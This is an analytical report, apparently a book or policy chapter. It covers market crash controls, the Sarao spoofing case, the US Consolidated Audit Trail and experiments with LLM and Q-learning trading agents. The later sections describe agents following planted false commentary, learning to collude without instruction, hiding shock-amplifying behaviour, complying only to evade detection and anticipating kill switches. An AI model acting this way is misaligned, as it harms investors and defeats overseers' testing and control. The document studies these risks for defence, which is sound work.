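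A common halt would have given traders time to add collateral. A UK Government study of coordinated circuit breakers makes this argument about margin calls in general, though it states that any discussion of the benefits has to rest on logic rather than evidence. A halt would also have interrupted the cycle of forced sales causing more forced sales.

But the halt would have had to cover ordinary purchases of cryptocurrency as well as futures. If only the futures exchanges had stopped, prices could have kept falling elsewhere, and traders with ten times leverage would have lost their whole stake once prices had fallen 10%. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, at which a fall of 0.8% is enough. A long partial halt could have left the exchanges with larger losses and a greater number of profitable positions to close when they reopened.

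No regulator has authority over all these venues. The companies that run Binance and OKX could stop trading on their own exchanges, and the small group that controls Hyperliquid has taken emergency measures before. Chitra considers such measures nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange. A voluntary agreement among the large exchanges to halt together would be fragile, because any exchange that stayed open could attract the others' customers.

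Most of the research since the crash has focused on improving auto-deleveraging instead. Chitra finds that the fairest method is to take the same proportion from every profitable trader, which a few exchanges already do. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) proposes choosing positions to close by how much risk closing them removes from the exchange. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) separates deciding how much of a loss the exchange should cover from deciding which traders bear the rest. An exchange can adopt any of these methods without its rivals' agreement, but even a perfect method would only divide losses that have already occurred.

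Exchanges may have little commercial reason to change how they use auto-deleveraging. By the end of November 2025, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half, which some commentators blamed on its treatment of profitable traders. Binance had recovered, even though Chitra's comparison suggests that it had overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid had.

Ledger Insights' *BIS paper proposes bank-style regulation for large crypto exchanges* reports that Garcia Ocampo and colleagues want regulators to apply prudential requirements to the largest exchanges, adapted to what each one does. Larger reserves would let an exchange absorb more losses before it drew on its customers' profits, but they would not make exchanges in different countries halt trading at the same time. Central Banking's *BIS paper sounds alarm on gaps in crypto intermediary regulation*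 notes that international cooperation is already a challenge.

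## Finding out afterwards: the Sarao case and the US audit trail

Automatic limits, bands and pauses can stop harmful trades without anyone knowing who caused them or why, so investigators have to find that out later. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, CFTC and SEC staff published preliminary findings within 12 days, but their final report took almost five months, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Gensler and Schapiro (2010), in *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*, praised their staffs for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events". The final report focused on the mutual fund's selling program and named no manipulator.

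For much of that day, a trader in London had been filling the E-mini order book with sell orders he did not intend to execute. US prosecutors did not charge him until 2015.

### Sarao's layering program

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' home in Hounslow, west London. He made money by spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He mainly did this by layering, or placing several such orders at neighbouring prices.

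*British trader Navinder Singh Sarao arrested and charged over 2010 "flash crash"*, by City AM, quotes the CFTC's description of Sarao's program. In about June 2009, he modified a common off-the-shelf trading platform so it could place four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once. As the market moved, the program kept the orders a few price steps above the best selling price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them.

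When it settled its case, the CFTC (2016) reported that on 6 May 2010 the program ran for a total of more than 4 hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. At times the orders were worth more than $200 million, or about 3,600 contracts, and they made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the book. The program averaged about five changes a second, which is very slow for high-frequency trading.

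According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, Sarao admitted placing thousands of spoof orders from at least January 2009 to April 2014, often while buying at artificially low prices or selling at artificially high ones. He made at least $12.8 million this way. The CFTC had originally put his profits at more than $40 million.

The case began with a whistleblower, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman, which has an interest in stressing its client's role. Prosecutors filed a sealed complaint in February 2015, and British police arrested Sarao that April. He fought extradition for a year, as Greenberg Traurig's *The US Attorney, CFTC and Navinder Sarao* (2016) recounts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

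Sarao had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail and a year of home detention. Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for no more prison time. LBC's *'Hound of Hounslow' trader Navinder Sarao, who caused 2010 flash crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors praised his help in catching other offenders and accepted that greed had not motivated him.

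### Did he contribute to the crash?

Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 'flash crash'* (2015) reported that the charges were the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the Flash Crash. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's layering in the hours before the fall had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. This is plausible because the E-mini was short of buyers that afternoon, and a trader who sees a large quantity for sale just above the current price has good reason to wait before buying.

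But the timing doesn't fit this theory well. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. If the orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover. They could still have done lasting damage by driving buyers away earlier in the day, though this is harder to show.

His orders were also small compared with the fund's sale of 75,000 contracts, nearly all of which traded or were about to. He used the program on more than 400 trading days, by Hagens Berman's count, without causing a crash on the others. Layering alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash, but it may have mattered more in a market that was already fragile.

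Sarao's guilty plea does not settle whether he caused the 2010 flash crash. He admitted spoofing on the day of the crash and moving prices artificially, but the Justice Department's summary of his admissions does not mention the crash. LBC's statement that he caused it goes well beyond this evidence. He was probably a minor contributor at most. A better test would compare buyers' behavior on days when he used his spoofing program with their behavior on similar days when he did not.

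Themis Trading's *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015) argued that the more important issue was how regulators had let the manipulation continue for five years.

### Why limits and halts miss spoofing

Traders may lawfully place and cancel large sell orders slightly above the market price, as market makers routinely do. Spoofing is illegal because the trader never meant to trade, and a pre-trade check cannot detect that intention from a single order.

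The other controls have similar weaknesses. Orders a point or so from the market were well inside CME's price band of 12 points. An exposure limit may give little weight to orders that are unlikely to trade. A circuit breaker reacts to large price moves, but a spoofer can profit from a very small one. A kill switch would work, but somebody has to suspect the trader before using it.

In an invented example, a trader uses five large sell orders to buy 40 E-mini contracts cheaply. The pattern becomes visible only when someone examines the orders together.

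| Time | What happens | Best selling price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The trader places five sell orders of 600 contracts each, at prices from 1,151.00 to 1,152.00 | 1,150.25 |
| 10:00:03 | Other sellers see the extra supply and lower their prices. The trader's program moves its five orders down by half a point | 1,149.75 |
| 10:00:05 | The trader buys 40 contracts at 1,149.75 | 1,149.75 |
| 10:00:06 | The trader cancels all five sell orders | 1,149.75 |
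| 10:00:15 | Prices have recovered, and the trader sells the 40 contracts at 1,150.25 | 1,150.25 |

The trader makes half a point on 40 contracts, which at $50 a point is $1,000.

A surveillance program can search order records for this sequence. It can look first for the imbalance between 3,000 contracts on one side of the book and a purchase of 40 on the other, then measure how soon the trader cancels the large orders after the small one trades. A genuine market maker that has just bought contracts usually wants to sell them, so it has little reason to cancel its sell orders then.

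One such sequence proves little. Good news might lead an honest trader to buy and to withdraw sell orders at the same time, although that trader would be less likely to sell again ten seconds later for a tiny profit. Repetition is much stronger evidence. Suppose the trader's large orders normally have a 10% chance of being cancelled in any given second. Over 50 purchases, about five cancellations would fall within a second of the purchase by coincidence. If 45 did, coincidence could be practically ruled out.

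Even then, the statistics show only a link between the cancellations and the purchases. Investigators still need evidence of intent, such as messages or the way a program works. Sarao's program, for example, kept moving its sell orders away from buyers, which makes little sense for someone who wants to sell.

In the example, trade records alone would show an ordinary purchase and sale of 40 contracts, but not the other 3,000. A spoofer could also place the deceptive orders through one broker and the genuine ones through another, so that neither broker saw the whole pattern.

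### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The E-mini traded on a single platform, but US shares trade on many. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explained that regulators could not practically follow an order as brokers split it up and sent it to different markets. Existing records often did not identify the customer or show that two sets of orders came from the same customer. The SEC's main system for requesting data from brokers, the electronic blue sheets, covered only completed trades.

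The SEC proposed a remedy 20 days after the Flash Crash and adopted it in 2012 as Rule 613. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), for shares and listed options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report when they receive or create an order, send it elsewhere, change it, cancel it or execute it. Each report carries an identifier, which the database uses to link the reports into a full history of the order.

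If a fund sends its broker an order for 10,000 shares and the broker divides it among three exchanges, investigators can trace all three parts back to the fund's order. A separate customer code links a customer's orders across different brokers, which would expose a spoofer who places deceptive orders through one broker and genuine orders through another.

The database does not cover futures, so it would not have contained Sarao's E-mini orders. Investigators of another crash like the one in 2010 would still have to combine its data with the futures exchange's records.

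Clock errors also limit what the audit trail can show. Rules the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms' clocks to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, two events almost a tenth of a second apart can appear in the wrong order. Regulators could still use these timestamps to find layering that lasts several seconds, but not to tell which of two brokers acted first in a race lasting a few millionths of a second.

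The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the database only in 2016, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Jones Day (2025), which represented the trading firm Citadel Securities in a lawsuit against the SEC, puts the development cost at more than $1 billion. Running costs have also far exceeded the SEC's estimate.

| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
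| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first budget for 2025) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 |

The audit trail's annual cost rose less than fivefold while the number of records grew more than tenfold, so each record cost less than half as much as the SEC had expected. SEC chair Paul Atkins nevertheless said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". Much of the growth in records came from options, where the median number of quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Exchanges have proposed cutting costs by leaving out options market makers' quotes (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025), but this would leave a large gap in any search for spoofing in options.

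### Objections over privacy and funding

The database's critics see it as mass surveillance. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, has called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and a Texas lawsuit described it as "dystopian surveillance", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*.

The SEC has responded by removing personal data from the audit trail. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names and addresses. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the details they already held. Investigators can still follow a customer's trading using the code assigned to that customer, but they must ask the broker who the customer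 is.

This greatly reduces what a thief could learn from the database, but it adds a step for investigators. It does not satisfy critics who object to the code itself. In July, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported that SEC case files had leaked, which gave these critics another argument. The leak is a reason to doubt the SEC's security in general, but it did not show that anyone had broken into the audit trail.

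*In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2025) objects on constitutional grounds that Congress never authorised the database or the charges that pay for it. The SEC replies that existing law on record-keeping and the national market system gives it that authority.

Objections to the funding have had more success in court. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court found the plan "arbitrary and capricious". Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* reports that the court also criticised the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database in place.

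The SEC relaxed some of the audit trail's requirements in September 2025 to save money, and the exchanges cut its 2026 budget to about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding plan under which the exchanges and FINRA together pay a third of the cost, buyers' brokers pay a third and sellers' brokers pay a third. Exchanges may not charge brokers a new fee that directly passes on their share, and charges to brokers end in March 2028. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities sued again within days, according to the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*.

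On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 613 and running the database itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information. Several of the groups that had fought over who should pay for the database support public funding, including Citadel, Nasdaq and the brokers' trade body SIFMA. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1.

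*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the proposal would save more than $100 million a year. Subtracting that from the 2026 budget would leave about $56 million, roughly the original estimate for a database a tenth of the size. The $100 million figure therefore probably includes savings that the exchanges had already made.

Public funding would give Congress a regular say over the database, which would partly answer the complaint that Congress never approved one. It would also risk leaving the SEC short of money in a year when trading surged or Congress wanted to cut spending.

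### Does punishment deter?

Knight Capital and Citigroup lost money through their own mistakes, so they had reason to prevent a repeat even without a fine. Spoofing is profitable until the authorities catch the trader, so preventing it depends mostly on the threat of punishment. That threat can be effective only if the authorities can identify the person or firm responsible and act before too much harm is done, and if that person or firm fears the penalty.

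The record is most encouraging on identifying who placed the orders. Exchange records tied the E-mini orders to Sarao's account, and the CAT's customer code should make it easier to trace traders who use several brokers. But someone first has to suspect a particular pattern of trading. Sarao's case depended on a whistleblower, even though the E-mini traded on a single exchange that kept its own records.

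The penalty is less convincing. Suppose a spoofer expects to make $12.8 million and has a 10% chance of being caught. If the authorities take back the profit when they catch him, they would also need to fine him about $115 million to reduce his expected gain to zero. With a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of $12.8 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore deter as much as a much larger fine, and Sarao's light sentence may have been worthwhile if his cooperation helped prosecutors catch others.

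Sarao does not seem to have thought in these terms. He told prosecutors that he saw trading as a video game in which the aim was to collect points, and the prospect of prison evidently did not stop him. The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year* reports that some lawyers thought even the home detention could not be enforced outside the US.

The authorities were also slow. Prosecutors filed their complaint against Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, and the judge sentenced him almost five years after that. The CFTC alleged that he was still manipulating the market on 6 April 2015, nearly two months after prosecutors filed the complaint under seal. His arrest may have discouraged other spoofers, but the number cannot be estimated from one prosecution, and the record excludes traders who were never caught.

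Proving intent was relatively easy in this case because a person had asked for a program that kept its orders away from buyers. It would be much harder if a trading program learned to manipulate prices, or to collude with other programs, without anyone telling it to.

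## AI trading agents: experiments and the Bank of England's proposals

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that trading programs in simulated markets can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. In real markets, most firms still seem to give only a small role to AI trading agents, which are machine-learning systems that choose and carry out trades with little human direction.

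### How much AI agents trade on their own

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Her source for how firms used AI was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body.

An earlier survey by the Dutch markets regulator had similar findings about firms that trade with their own money. According to Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, these firms widely used machine learning, but mostly relied on simple statistical methods for finding patterns in the order book and recent prices. He understood that some firms used neural networks to find trading signals, then built those signals into conventional algorithms, whose behaviour is easier to predict.

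Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest rewards. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes autonomous AI as spreading across payments, trading and investment services. These accounts rely largely on what firms say about themselves, and none measures the share of orders placed by AI agents. Most of the evidence on how such agents would behave in a market therefore comes from experiments.

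### Do AI agents follow the herd?

Traders herd when they ignore their private information and copy what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, also herd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and can see all earlier trades. In every round the traders say what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, and a computer then picks which trader will trade. A market maker raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale.

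In the first version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal and adjusts the price fully. After two purchases the price is 84. A trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 70 and sell, so herding is never profitable.

In the second version, the market maker thinks most orders probably carry no information and so moves the price only slightly. The traders know that orders are more informative than the market maker thinks, so after two purchases even a trader with a bad signal should buy.

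| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with a good signal | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 54 | 84 | 49 |
| 2 | 58 | 92 | 69 |

Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

| Share of decisions | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed the signal | 46% | 61% |
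| First version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: followed the signal | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version, and when they ignored their signals, they traded against the majority. Their explanations show that they often avoided herding by mistake. In nearly two-thirds of cases they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30, although several earlier sales suggested that the asset was worthless. In the second version, herding would have been the better choice in 37% of decisions.

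The average also covers large differences between models. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less often than the finance professionals. Most of the two models' other decisions only partly contradicted the signal, such as buying on good news but declining to sell on bad.

Hansen and Lee then tried to make the agents herd. In their summary, they say they guided the models towards profit-maximising decisions, but in the prompt they also told the models when it was "optimal to follow the herd". In the second version, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, although Nova Pro still never did. Telling a model only to act as a professional trader who maximises profits for the firm changed little. A real firm can't give its agents the right answer in this way, but it might train them on past profits, and the experiment does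 not show whether that would lead to herding.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong choice every time, despite clear instructions about what the colours meant. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms used a model with such a weakness, their agents could all make the same mistake without copying each other.

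*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI agents were steadier than people. The study used a laboratory market known for producing bubbles. Traders could hold cash at 5% interest or buy an asset that paid 0.70 a period on average, which made the asset worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. The average price in markets of human traders typically differed from this value by about 21. In markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies, the difference was about 0.7. Some other models produced bubbles, though much smaller ones, and so did one of the three markets that mixed different models.

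The agents' strategies also varied less than people's did. This did no harm in a market where anyone could calculate the right price. But share prices depend on uncertain news, and agents with similar strategies may all misinterpret it.

### When better models make the same mistake

Suppose 100 agents each receive a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, and the news is good. About 70 will buy and 30 will sell, so the price rises, as it should. If they all read the same signal, there is a 70% chance that all 100 will buy and a 30% chance that all 100 will sell. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their errors no longer cancel out.

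Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this mathematically. They divide each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder across *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios, which varied in prices, trends and analysts' opinions. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging could not remove 0.010 of it.

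| Number of agents | Variance if their errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Ross and colleagues tested groups of up to eight, so the last row is an extrapolation.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a company had no significant effect. If this holds more widely, regulators could not solve the problem just by encouraging firms to use different AI suppliers.

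The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six of the pairs. Less capable models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model. Good models may also have similar remainders because they interpreted the same analysts' opinions correctly, rather than because they made the same errors.

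Ross and colleagues next put agents into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the session, then fell to $90 after two-thirds. Each market combined copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI agents trading, the average error ranged from $1.33 for a Gemini model to $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

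The result reversed when the agents received false commentary. In each round, every agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset at $92 to $96 and sell at $100. With only AI agents trading, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

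The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measured how readily the models follow instructions in the text they read. Real traders would usually find someone who disagreed, but a convincing forgery or a manipulated news feed could briefly create similar conditions, and a fast agent might trade on the false information before anyone published a correction.

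The experiment does not fully establish the paper's central claim that better models create riskier markets. The correlations were between different models, but each simulated market used copies of just one. A direct test would compare markets of different strong models with markets of different weak ones.

### How programs can learn to collude

Dou and colleagues studied another way that many agents can harm a market. In their simulated market, several speculators know what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on this knowledge, the price quickly moves towards the true value and leaves them little profit. If they all hold back, each earns more, but any one of them could gain in the short run by trading heavily.

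An invented example shows the incentives for two traders.

| Trader's choice | Profit if the rival holds back | Profit if the rival trades heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 4 |
| Trade heavily | 14 | 6 |

In a single round, each trader does better by trading heavily, so both do, and each earns 6. Over many rounds, they can earn more by both holding back. Suppose they do so until one of them trades heavily, and then both trade heavily for the next two rounds. The trader who did so first gains 4 at once and then loses 4 in each of those two rounds, for a net loss of 4.

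People usually need some communication to reach such an arrangement. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation. After a trade, it updates the relevant score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The program usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time. It has no information about its rivals or how the market works.

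The programs still learned to earn more than they would have by competing, in one of two ways. Where there was little random trading, prices revealed whether anyone had traded heavily. The programs learned to hold back after a modest price move and to trade heavily after a large one. The heavy trading worked like the punishment in the example, although nobody had programmed it. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

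Where random trading made prices too noisy for this, the programs colluded through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose trading heavily earns 10 on average and holding back earns 9. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for heavy trading to 6, it switches to holding back and rarely tries heavy trading again. If good luck raises the estimate to 14, the program keeps trading heavily and its estimate falls back towards 10. It therefore corrects its overestimates but rarely corrects its underestimates. When several programs make this error, they all hold back, and each earns more than it would if they competed.

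Other investors lose from this, the market becomes less liquid, and prices contain less information about what assets are worth. The agents' behavior may also be legal, because competition authorities normally look for communication or a shared intention. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot occur without an agreement or intent. That is a reasonable objection to the word, but the harm to other investors is the same whatever the behavior is called.

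It is less clear whether real trading programs would learn the same behaviour. The simulated ones learned partly by making random trades against rivals doing the same, which would be expensive with real money, so a firm would probably train its program on past data or in its own simulation first. An outsider with the same information could also trade heavily and take some of the profits.

### How the results fit together

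Hansen and Lee gave each AI agent its own signal, tested whether it would copy other agents' trades, and found that the agents herded less than people. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same information, tested whether they would respond in the same way, and found that agents behaved more alike as they improved. The findings are compatible because agents that ignore other traders can still sell at the same moment if they have read the same news.

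Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make traders' responses to news more varied. Their experiment is poor evidence for this because its separate signals guaranteed some variety. In practice, firms buy many of the same news feeds and may use the same few models, which is closer to the conditions in Ross and colleagues' study. AI agents could therefore reduce slow bubbles driven by imitation while making sudden mistakes more widespread.

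Trading programs can collude without imitating one another or reacting to the same news. Dou and colleagues' programs adapted to one another through prices alone. Such collusion might never cause a crash, so it might never trigger a price band or circuit breaker.

None of these experiments tested a circuit breaker, an exposure limit or a kill switch. They also left out much of what made past crashes severe, including forced sales by traders who had borrowed money, market makers who withdrew, and selling that spread from one market to another. Leaving out these effects could make the simulations look safer than a real market. Other omissions could make them look more dangerous, because real firms can switch off a losing agent and people can buy when prices fall too far. The simulations can show that a kind of behaviour is possible and what makes it more likely, but not how likely an AI-driven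 crash is.

The models also become outdated quickly. All four in the herding experiment were at least a year and a half old by the end of 2026. Two versions of Claude gave different results in the colour test, which shows how much a result can depend on the model researchers choose.

### The Bank of England's warnings

In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, illustrated these risks with two imaginary trading agents. He stressed that he was describing possible future systems and had seen nothing like them in the market.

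The first agent, "Val", looks for assets whose prices differ from their true value. It would make markets more efficient in normal times, so investors would move their money to it and similar agents. Once most of the money followed one approach, a surprise the approach handled badly would affect everyone at once. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 after many firms had copied its methods.

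The second agent, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, and then act to make a shock worse. This behaviour could stay hidden on ordinary days, when there is no shock to worsen.

Hall proposed strict loss limits, human oversight with a kill switch, and tests in simulated markets with many other agents. He also proposed that firms search for unusual conditions in which an agent would make a shock worse, and repeat the tests because an agent that keeps learning can change. He suggested training agents on the regulatory rule book, then checking that they valued compliance itself and not just avoiding detection. This last check may be the hardest, because an agent that complies only to avoid detection is likely to behave well during a test.

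Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee later criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected the criticism in a letter, pointing to the Bank's scenario analysis and its plans to test for herding.

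Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is designed to do that testing. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents manage investment portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, move money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way at its last public update, on 4 June 2026, and BIS had announced no results.

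Project Logos could fill a gap in the research by comparing LLMs directly with rule-based managers. But it concerns portfolio decisions, so its results may have little relevance to agents that trade within fractions of a second.

In her June speech, Breeden said it would probably be unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, now Finance's Chinese-language report on the event, says she also insisted that a human must be responsible for AI models, which she compared to teenagers who lie and behave differently when someone is watching. A manager can be accountable for an agent without approving each of its trades, as managers already are for ordinary algorithms.

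On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a new warning from Hall that such agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. Its summary links this mainly to cyber-attacks, operational failures and firms' dependence on the same technology and suppliers, and less to trading.

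### A market-wide switch for faulty AI

Breeden also asked whether markets would need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a subject for research and did not propose a design.

The simplest version would halt trading for everyone, as existing circuit breakers do, so nobody would have to work out which orders came from AI agents. But a halt helps only if something changes before trading resumes. The agents in the false-commentary experiment would keep selling if they paused for 15 minutes and then read the same comments. People would have to use the pause to correct the information or switch off the agents, and each firm would need to know that its own agent was part of the problem.

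A narrower switch would stop only AI agents and let people and conventional programs continue trading. The nearest existing rule is South Korea's sidecar, which suspends only program trading. It works because the exchange can tell program orders from others. An AI switch would need a similar way to identify AI orders, but many systems would be hard to classify, such as a conventional algorithm that executes an LLM's decision. If AI agents had become important market makers, the switch would also remove their buy orders when buyers were most needed.

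An LLM agent might also anticipate the switch by reading the rule and working out that it should sell before the threshold, whereas the trading models that firms used in 1997 took no account of halts. A trigger that is hard to predict would reduce this magnet effect but also make it harder for honest firms to prepare.

### Are existing rules enough?

Hall himself gave some arguments against new rules. Regulators already hold managers responsible for what their algorithms do, so he was unsure whether regulators needed to require firms to train agents on the rule book. Existing limits on orders and exposure apply whether an order comes from a person, a simple program or an LLM. Firms also have their own reason to be careful, because an unpredictable agent can lose them a lot of money.

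Rules that apply to any technology also spare regulators from having to define AI or rewrite the law with each new model, and a firm cannot escape them by renaming its software. The failures at Knight and Citigroup came from poor use of available controls, which suggests that better enforcement might prevent more harm than new rules for AI.

This argument is convincing for a single faulty agent. An order that is too large is equally dangerous whatever produced it, and a hard block can stop it without anyone having to understand the agent's reasoning. Breeden's doubts concern what happens beyond one firm. She pointed out that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, and argued that regulators must ask whether the system as a whole can detect and contain their behaviour.

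Suppose 20 firms each use an agent that stays within its limits, and all 20 agents sell because of the same false report. Every manager may have followed the rules, and none could have seen the danger by testing one agent alone. A regulator could find it by running the firms' agents together on the same information. The regulator would need access to the agents, or at least to their responses in a common test, but not necessarily separate trading rules for AI.

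Collusion is harder for the existing rules to address. A manager can confirm that an agent has not communicated with rivals without discovering that it has learned to trade less. Testing the agent against copies of itself might reveal this, but the law would also have to specify whether the manager must act on the result. If each firm's agent has independently learned that trading less is more profitable, a rule against secret agreements gives no firm a reason to change its agent's behaviour.

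## Whether the controls carry over to AI agents outside markets

Most AI agents do work unrelated to trading, such as writing software, sending messages, filling in forms and buying things. They often act faster than the people responsible for them could read a list of their actions. Several writers have suggested controlling these agents with methods from finance. Their case is strongest for agents that are merely fast, and weaker for agents that can plan.

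### The case for borrowing from finance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He drew three lessons from the Flash Crash. First, simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects. Second, a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the fund's selling program did when it treated volume as a sign of liquidity. Third, automation also helped end the crash, because CME had installed a pause that took effect without human approval. Bostrom thought advanced AI would need "pre-installed and automatically executing safety functionality", since live human supervision would be too slow.

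*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) instead credits the recovery to human intervention. Bostrom's account fits the E-mini better, although how much the pause contributed is uncertain. Frazier's account better fits the individual shares that recovered only after staff restarted their programs.

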